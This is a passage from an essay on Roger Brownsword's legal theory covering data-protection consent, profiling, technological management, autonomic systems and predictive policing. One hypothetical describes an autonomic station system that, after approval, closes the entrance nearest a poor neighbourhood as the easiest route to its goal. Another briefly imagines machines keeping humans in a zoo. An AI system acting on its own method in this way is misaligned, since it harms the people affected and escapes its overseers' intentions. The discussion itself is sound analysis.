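In a smart society, then, each person keeps only the power to waive her own rights, within limits that regulators must enforce regardless of what people click. Regulators therefore have to do much more than in a system where each person guards her own data.

### Consent in EU and UK law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took full effect in May 2018, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. This definition closely matches the conditions in the 2007 book. Under Article 7, a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A request to use someone's data "for commercial purposes" is too vague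 to produce valid consent, as *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out.

Consent is one of six lawful bases for processing personal data in Article 6. An organisation can instead rely on a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the need to protect someone's life, a task in the public interest, or its own legitimate interests unless the person's interests override them. Article 9 generally bans the processing of health and genetic data, with ten exceptions that include explicit consent and scientific research.

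The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the EU, in the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a basis, "recognised legitimate interests", for listed purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. It also lets people consent to an area of scientific research when researchers cannot yet say exactly what they will study.

European law therefore avoids both fallacies, at least on paper. Dove and Chen, in *Should consent for data processing be privileged in health research?*, call it a common misperception that an organisation may not process data without consent. This misperception is a legal form of the Fallacy of Necessity. On the Fallacy of Sufficiency, Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, in *The role of consent in an algorithmic society*, quote a Council of Europe text which says that consent "does not waive the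 need to respect the basic principles" of data protection. A company with Anna's valid consent must still keep her data accurate and secure.

Countries differ over how much priority to give consent in health research. Dove and Chen report that Ireland's 2018 regulations required explicit consent unless a committee declared that the public interest in the research significantly outweighed the public interest in asking for consent, while the UK's Health Research Authority recommended that researchers rely on another legal basis. A volunteer who agrees to take part in a British study may therefore assume that she has also agreed to the processing of her data, when the university is relying on its public task. If she later withdraws from the study, the university may be able to keep her data.

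Dove and Chen call the confusion between these two kinds of agreement "consent misconception". They recommend that the law encourage consent to data processing without requiring it. Researchers who proceed without consent should, in their view, show either that the processing is in the public interest or that asking would be impracticable. Brownsword's principle supports a similar approach, but he would want to know whose rights the public interest was based on.

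### Whether anyone is in control

In *The trouble with European data protection law*, written in 2014 while the GDPR was still a draft, the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops argued that the whole approach rests on the delusion that individuals can control what happens to their data. He argued that they cannot, and that the law should not be based on the idea that they can. Most people tick the consent box without reading the terms. If they did read the terms and disliked them, they would usually have no better option, because rival services offered much the same terms.

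Koops also thinks better design cannot solve the problem. A short notice with icons is easy to use but tells people little about what they are agreeing to. A notice that explains the processing properly takes so long to read that people will not put up with it for every website and app. Companies can also deliberately design consent requests to discourage refusal. Custers and colleagues describe cookie banners that make the most intrusive setting the default, so that refusing takes more effort, or that steer people towards a middle option which still allows tracking.

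People can have even less choice when a government asks for consent. Dutch municipalities were taking over parts of social care when Koops wrote, and many planned to rely on consent for sharing files between local authorities. Someone who needed care could agree to the sharing or go without help. An early draft of the GDPR would have barred consent as a legal basis where there was a significant imbalance between the parties. Both the European Parliament and the Council removed the rule from their versions, but Recital 43 of the final text keeps a weaker form of it and mentions public authorities in particular.

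Brownsword has a good reply to much of this. By the standards of the 2007 book, consent must be unforced and informed. Many of the clicks that Koops describes are therefore not consent, because the person had no real choice or could not understand the terms, and a company cannot use them to answer a complaint. Regulators have sometimes taken this view. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about take-it-or-leave-it terms at Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on the day the GDPR became enforceable. In January 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million, partly because the company had not obtained valid consent for personalised advertising.

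But the reply does not give people more time to read. If a service needs real consent for every use of data, and people can give real consent only a few times a week, most services must either stop or find another justification. Brownsword's principle implies that these services lack consent, but it does not specify which other justifications are good enough. It would work best if the law reserved consent for a small number of serious decisions, such as whether an insurer may see Anna's heart readings, and left regulators to ban or permit most other uses without asking her.

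### What one person's consent does to others

Emmanouil Bougiakiotis goes further and would abolish consent even if people understood everything they signed. *The Case for Control Without Consent in Data Privacy Law* (August 2024) argues that a decision to share one's own data concerns other people as much as oneself. Bougiakiotis applies the harm principle, the idea that people's freedom ends where they harm others, to these side effects, which economists call externalities. He concludes that consent cannot justify imposing such burdens on others.

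Brownsword also treats privacy as a public good, which rational people will fail to protect if each decides alone. Suppose an insurer offers each of its 100 customers £20 to share the readings from their watches. Each customer who accepts improves the insurer's predictions slightly, which raises every other customer's premium by 50p. Each customer gains £20 by sharing, whatever the others do, so they all share. Each then pays £49.50 more in premiums because the other 99 shared. All 100 could give free and fully informed consent and still end up £29.50 worse off each than if nobody had shared.

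Bougiakiotis would keep people's other data rights and use those rights to give people control. Koops would doubt that this helps, because he thinks the rights to see, correct and erase data are nearly as theoretical as consent. Schrems got 1,222 pages of his data out of Facebook, but few people have his persistence. But Google received 91,000 removal requests within about two months of a 2014 ruling that let people ask search engines to remove certain links to their names. People evidently use a right when they can see what it does for them.

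Brownsword can agree with Bougiakiotis that Anna's consent does not bind anyone else, because to think otherwise is to commit the Fallacy of Sufficiency. He can add that if consent were abolished, either Anna could not share her heart readings even with researchers she wanted to help, or others could use them without asking her. A right to object afterwards is a poor substitute for consent, because she would first have to find out about the use, and her silence would count in the company's favour.

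The insurance example is harder for Brownsword because he has to say whether Anna infringes the other customers' rights by costing them 50p each. If she does not, nobody has wronged anybody, and a rights-based theory offers little basis for objecting to a result that leaves all 100 people worse off. If she does, she would seem to need permission from the other 99 before sharing her own heartbeat data.

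The customers could avoid this problem by deciding together. Gutwirth and colleagues report a proposal by Lee Bygrave and Dag Wiese Schartum for collective consent, which would give individuals more bargaining power against the organisations that hold their data. Bygrave and Schartum thought it would probably be hard to achieve under existing law. A customers' association could refuse the insurer's offer for all 100 customers and save each of them £29.50. But if Anna never joined the association, its decision is not her consent, and Brownsword would have to justify binding her to it in some other way.

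## Profiling, automated environments and human choice

If everyone in a town freely agrees to let the police build profiles from their phones, bank records and street cameras, none of them can complain that the profiling infringes their right to privacy. Brownsword thinks it could still damage something they share, a setting where people can learn to behave well by choice. According to the contents list of Hildebrandt and Gutwirth's edited book, the second half of "Knowing Me, Knowing You" is about profiling and the public interest. Its three headings are the chaplain's concern, panopticon profiling and exclusionary profiling. Brownsword also discusses all three subjects in open-access articles.

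### The chaplain's concern

The chaplain comes from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes aversion therapy called Ludovico's Technique, which leaves him too frightened of pain to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain objects that Alex "ceases also to be a creature capable of moral choice". Dr Brodsky, who pioneered the treatment, replies that he cares only about cutting crime.

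Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, broadly sides with the chaplain, but thinks he goes too far in claiming that it is better to choose wrong than to do right through conditioning. "Before there can be a moral life, there has to be life", he writes, and that applies to Alex's victims as much as to Alex. Brownsword defends the weaker claim that it is better for people to do right by choice, and for the right reason, than because someone has conditioned them. He thinks the capacity to choose to do right for the right reason is close to the essence of human dignity.

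People can only choose to do right if they could also do wrong, so their neighbours have to bear some risk. Brownsword explores how much risk is acceptable by comparing two imaginary communities. On the East coast, the authorities make rules and citizens decide whether to obey them. On the West coast, the authorities design products, places and even people so that nobody can break the rules. He assumes that the West coast authorities follow morality as best they understand it. Their citizens are safe, but they have no say in the rules and no choice about keeping them.

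This is why the chaplain's concern is about a public interest. A community in which people act from conscience depends on many people having had the chance to develop a conscience, and Anna cannot give up that chance for everyone else.

A sceptic might say that nobody has a real choice anyway, because physical causes determine everything people do. Brownsword admits that he cannot settle this, but points out that the objection applies equally to the West coast, whose authorities also believe they are freely choosing to do the right thing.

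### Panopticon profiling

The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could look into any cell and the prisoners could never tell whether he was looking. In the 2006 article, Brownsword uses the phrase "panopticon strategy" for a proposal to use technology only to detect crimes and identify offenders.

In a hypothetical railway station, cameras recognise every passenger and check their faces against ticket sales. Anna's brother Ben can still jump over the barrier, but he knows a fine will reach his phone before he gets home. He still has a choice, although one option has become very unattractive.

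Brownsword thinks this distorts the choice. If punishment is almost certain, Ben will buy a ticket out of self-interest, and honesty will have little to do with his decision. Plato's story of the Ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, shows the opposite situation, in which someone who could never be caught would have only moral reasons to behave well.

Brownsword also gives the obvious reply that many people already obey the law because they fear punishment, so better detection makes only a difference of degree. Whether that difference matters is partly an empirical question. Beyleveld and Brownsword cite a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini of day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. The study is good evidence that a penalty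 can weaken a sense of obligation, but it involved small fines that parents were willing to pay, and it does not show that people watched by cameras become less honest.

### Exclusionary profiling

Suppose that the station refuses to let Ben in because a computer program has given him a high risk score. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* (2017), Brownsword gives a similar example in which an airline refuses to fly a man called John Doe from London to New York. If Doe would have tried to bring down the plane, it is hard to see a reasonable objection to the refusal. But the prediction may be wrong, or may depend on data about other people who resemble him.

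An English tribunal dealt with a milder version of this problem in 1991, in *CCN Systems v Data Protection Registrar*. Lenders were assessing applicants partly on the debts of unrelated people who had lived at the same address. The tribunal accepted that this information helped predict who would repay, but ruled that using it was unfair to the applicant. Brownsword points out that much more is at stake when a court uses such data to refuse bail.

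Refusing Ben also differs from fining him because it gives him no chance to behave well. Brownsword draws on the legal scholar Nicola Lacey, who contrasts two ways of holding people responsible for crime. A court can ask whether the accused had the capacity to obey the law but did not, or it can condemn the accused for bad character. Risk scores encourage judgements of character. Even the passengers who get in have some reason to worry, since they are travelling only because a program has classed them as safe.

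### Making the forbidden act impossible

The station could instead install tall gates that open only for a valid ticket, and platform screens with doors that open only when a train has stopped. Ben can then neither travel without paying nor push anybody onto the track. Brownsword calls this technological management. Beyleveld and Brownsword define it as using the design of products, places or persons, or the automation of processes, to control which options people have in practice. It may force or rule out actions that would otherwise be subject only to rules. It may also remove the people who would otherwise take part, as a driverless train removes the driver.

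The cameras are not technological management, because Ben can still break the rule. The risk score is not technological management either, since it is only a judgement about him. If a guard reads the score and tells Ben to leave, Ben could defy the order. But if the gate automatically stays shut when Ben approaches, the station is using technological management to enforce the judgement.

These differences affect what Ben can complain about. The platform screens take an option away from everybody without casting suspicion on anyone, while the risk score leaves most passengers alone but singles Ben out, perhaps by mistake. Someone could reasonably welcome the screens and reject the score, even though the screens control more people.

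### What people hand over to machines

IBM proposed autonomic computing in 2001, naming it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. IBM wanted computer systems to configure themselves, improve their own performance, repair their own faults and defend themselves against attack. People would set the goals and the system would work out how to meet them. An autonomic station set up to prevent dangerous crowding, for example, might decide when to close each entrance.

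The title of Brownsword's 2013 chapter on such systems, *Autonomy, delegation, and responsibility*, links people's freedom to what they delegate and who is responsible for the result. He discusses the same issues in the 2017 article, using an example from Mireille Hildebrandt. In it, Diana, a sales representative for a hotel group, has a digital assistant that runs across her phone, house, car and office, and deals with other systems such as traffic control and healthcare.

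Diana can hand over more or less of her life to the assistant. If she lets it choose her books and restaurants, it may get so good at predicting her tastes that she finds it hard to change them. Brownsword worries more about moral decisions. Suppose an old friend of Diana's falls ill during an important trade fair. If she asks the assistant whether she has overlooked anything, the decision is still hers. But if the assistant confirms her place at the fair and sends the friend flowers, Diana may get the result she would have chosen without thinking about her friend.

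Brownsword argues that a human being need not always approve a machine's decision at the moment it acts. In his discussion of self-driving cars, people exercise their responsibility earlier, when designers decide how the car will behave and the community agrees the terms on which it may be used, which he calls a social licence. A car that minimises deaths is therefore carrying out a human judgement. If people reasonably disagree, for example about whether a car should sacrifice its passenger or a child in a tunnel, he suggests that each user might have to confirm the default setting or choose another.

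This answer works best for machines that keep doing what their designers intended. An autonomic system may change its methods after the community has approved it. The station's system might close the entrance nearest a poor neighbourhood because that is the easiest way to prevent crowding, although no designer or voter considered that option. Brownsword allows for a review when a machine does unexpected harm. But a licence from the whole community does not settle who must look for such harm or compensate the people who had to walk further.

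### The commons conditions and precaution

To decide which of these losses matter most, Brownsword divides the commons conditions, which regulators must protect first, into three sets in his 2017 article.

- The conditions for human existence include a habitable planet, food, water, and protection from disease and violence.
- The conditions for agency allow people to choose their own purposes, work out how to achieve them, follow rules and form their own identity. People also need enough trust in one another to make plans.
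- The conditions for moral choice allow people to develop their own view of what is right and to act on it.

If intelligent machines kept a few well-fed humans in a zoo, the machines would satisfy the conditions for human existence but destroy those for agency. In *A Clockwork Orange*, Alex survives but loses the conditions for moral choice. Brownsword thinks people with very different moral views should accept these commons conditions, even if they reject his argument for agents' rights.

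In Diana's case, Brownsword worries that widespread reliance on assistants could damage the conditions for moral choice. He would let assistants prompt people to ask moral questions, but offering moral advice "might be one functionality too many". This is probably the wrong place to draw the line. People have always taken moral advice from friends and priests, and an assistant that chose which questions to raise could influence Diana as much as one that gave its opinion. A better test might be whether she can still explain her decision and sometimes disagrees with the assistant.

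The article takes its title from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants feared their machines so much that they destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. Brownsword thinks precaution is justified but destruction is not. Restricting a technology that turns out to be harmless deprives people of its benefits, but allowing one that ruins the commons conditions deprives them of what all other benefits depend on. He therefore thinks regulators should be ready to act before they have proof of a threat to the commons. For lesser dangers, such as an addictive social network, they should weigh harms against benefits in the ordinary way.

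Brownsword proposes international agencies to watch for damage to the commons, and national commissions to help each community decide how it wants to use intelligent machines. He gives practical reasons against destroying the machines, including their commercial and military value and their use in saving lives. He expects a future of "working with the machines, rather than against them".

Medical machines also create a problem for Brownsword's argument for precaution, which assumes that only one side of a decision involves the commons. A machine that saves patients' lives protects the conditions for existence, but doctors who always defer to it may lose the habit of making their own moral judgements. When both sides involve the commons, Brownsword says that regulators should keep the total damage as small as possible, and he provisionally gives priority to existence over agency. That priority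 favours the medical machine, but it could also favour a great deal of surveillance.

### Predicting crime

Criminal justice raises this conflict because locking up a dangerous person protects other people's lives by taking away that person's freedom. Brownsword describes COMPAS, a program that American courts use in decisions about bail and sentencing. It uses more than a hundred factors to score each defendant from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or above counts as medium or high risk. Race is not one of the factors, but critics allege that the program wrongly gives high scores to more black defendants than white ones.

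Brownsword thinks that people who believe in rights will want defendants to know about such scores, receive reasons and have a chance to challenge them. He borrows an example from Koops, in which the authorities refuse a street food seller a licence to trade in a high-security area. If the reason is a drugs conviction from twenty years earlier, they can tell him so and he can argue that it no longer matters. If the score depends on a complicated combination of factors, independent auditors may have to check it instead. Brownsword accepts that complete openness could help professional criminals evade the system.

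In 2019 Beyleveld and Brownsword put forward a stricter theory by answering three questions. The first was why human rights should limit punishment at all. On their view of agents' rights, punishment is meant to denounce attacks on the conditions everyone needs in order to act, and deterrence is a welcome side effect. Punishment must therefore fall on the right person, fit the seriousness of the crime and restrict the offender no more than necessary.

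Beyleveld and Brownsword then ask whether the same limits apply when the state tries to prevent a crime. An opponent can object that a convicted man either committed the crime or did not, whereas nobody can check whether Ben would have committed a crime that the state prevented. They reply that courts have no direct access to the truth either and have to rely on evidence. More importantly, the state normally presumes that people will respect one another's rights. It abandons that presumption when it restricts Ben because of his profile, just as it does when it convicts somebody, so the restriction still accuses Ben even if the state calls it "risk management".

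They conclude that the state should restrict people in this way only if the evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that they would otherwise have committed a serious crime. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the person must be able to challenge it and demand an explanation. The same standard applies if the state restricts a class of people who fit a profile.

A simple calculation shows how demanding the 2019 standard is. Suppose that one in every 10,000 passengers would attack someone, and that a program identifies 99% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million passengers, it would flag 99 attackers and 9,999 harmless people, so a flagged passenger would have about a 1% chance of being an attacker. In 2017 Brownsword suggested that believers in rights might require, as a minimum, that machines produce no more false alarms than human judgement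 does. This program might easily meet that requirement, but it would fall far short of the 2019 standard. A flag might justify searching a passenger's bag, but not treating the passenger as a criminal.

By contrast, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has, since 2 February 2025, banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person, or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, to assess or predict their risk of committing a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

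The Act therefore rules out one basis for prediction, whereas Beyleveld and Brownsword set a standard of proof. A police force that combined a risk score with other evidence might comply with the Act and still be far from certain that the person would offend. The ban also concerns predictions about people, so it does not generally cover software that predicts where burglaries will happen.

Their remaining question was whether the state may go beyond rules and orders and use technological management to make crimes impossible. They answered that it may, with some reservations, which is notable because one of them had sided with the chaplain.

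### Whether moral life needs the option to do wrong

The passengers seem to lose nothing when the station puts screens along its platforms. Hardly any of them have ever thought of pushing a stranger under a train. They can still decide whether to help a man with a heavy suitcase, tell their families the truth and keep their promises. The screens may also save people from dying on the track. Brownsword acknowledges this kind of objection in the 2017 article, saying there is no reason to think locks and safes fatally damaged moral life in earlier centuries.

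In 2006 Brownsword had looked for a compromise that would protect victims without controlling Alex. He imagined everyone wearing light, permanent body armour, so that Alex could still choose to attack people but would feel as if he had hit a brick wall. Brownsword thought this deserved consideration, but anticipated the objection that Alex cannot learn to do right unless he can do real harm. Accepting that objection would mean leaving potential victims vulnerable for the sake of their attacker's moral education, which is hard to justify under a theory that gives them a right to life and safety.

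Beyleveld and Brownsword consider how technological management would affect different kinds of people. Those who already obey the law out of conscience lose the chance to show it, and might eventually forget that the forbidden act is wrong. Those who obey out of self-interest lose little. Opportunists can no longer commit the crime, which is good for their would-be victims, but the community may never learn that these opportunists need moral guidance. Beyleveld and Brownsword see no reason in principle to treat technological management as a last resort. One of their examples is the use of concrete barriers on bridges after a man drove into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge in 2017.

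The chaplain's concern is more convincing when applied to many such measures together. The philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens almost never do wrong, though they cannot explain why their behaviour is good. A single barrier would not produce such people, but a lifetime among automatic controls might. Brownsword compares the process to a rising temperature, which can become uncomfortable even though the change from warm to hot is a matter of degree. He leaves each community to judge when it has gone too far, which is difficult if its members have grown up with these controls.

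The concern is also much stronger when a rule may be unjust. Beyleveld and Brownsword take an example from the writer Evgeny Morozov about Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955. If sensors and facial recognition had allocated the seats, she could not have sat where she did. The objection about victims does not apply here, because her disobedience threatened nobody's safety and helped to end an injustice.

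Beyleveld and Brownsword therefore say that technological management should probably be a last resort if there is reasonable doubt that a measure protects the conditions for agency. It must also respect the rule of law, and people must continue to understand the moral reasons for it. The platform screens pass this test easily. The ticket gates are harder to assess, because they mainly protect the railway's income and would stop a protester from refusing to pay an unfair fare. Few people think ticket gates oppressive, though, so a community would also have to consider how likely people are to object to a rule on grounds of conscience, and whether objectors have other ways to resist.
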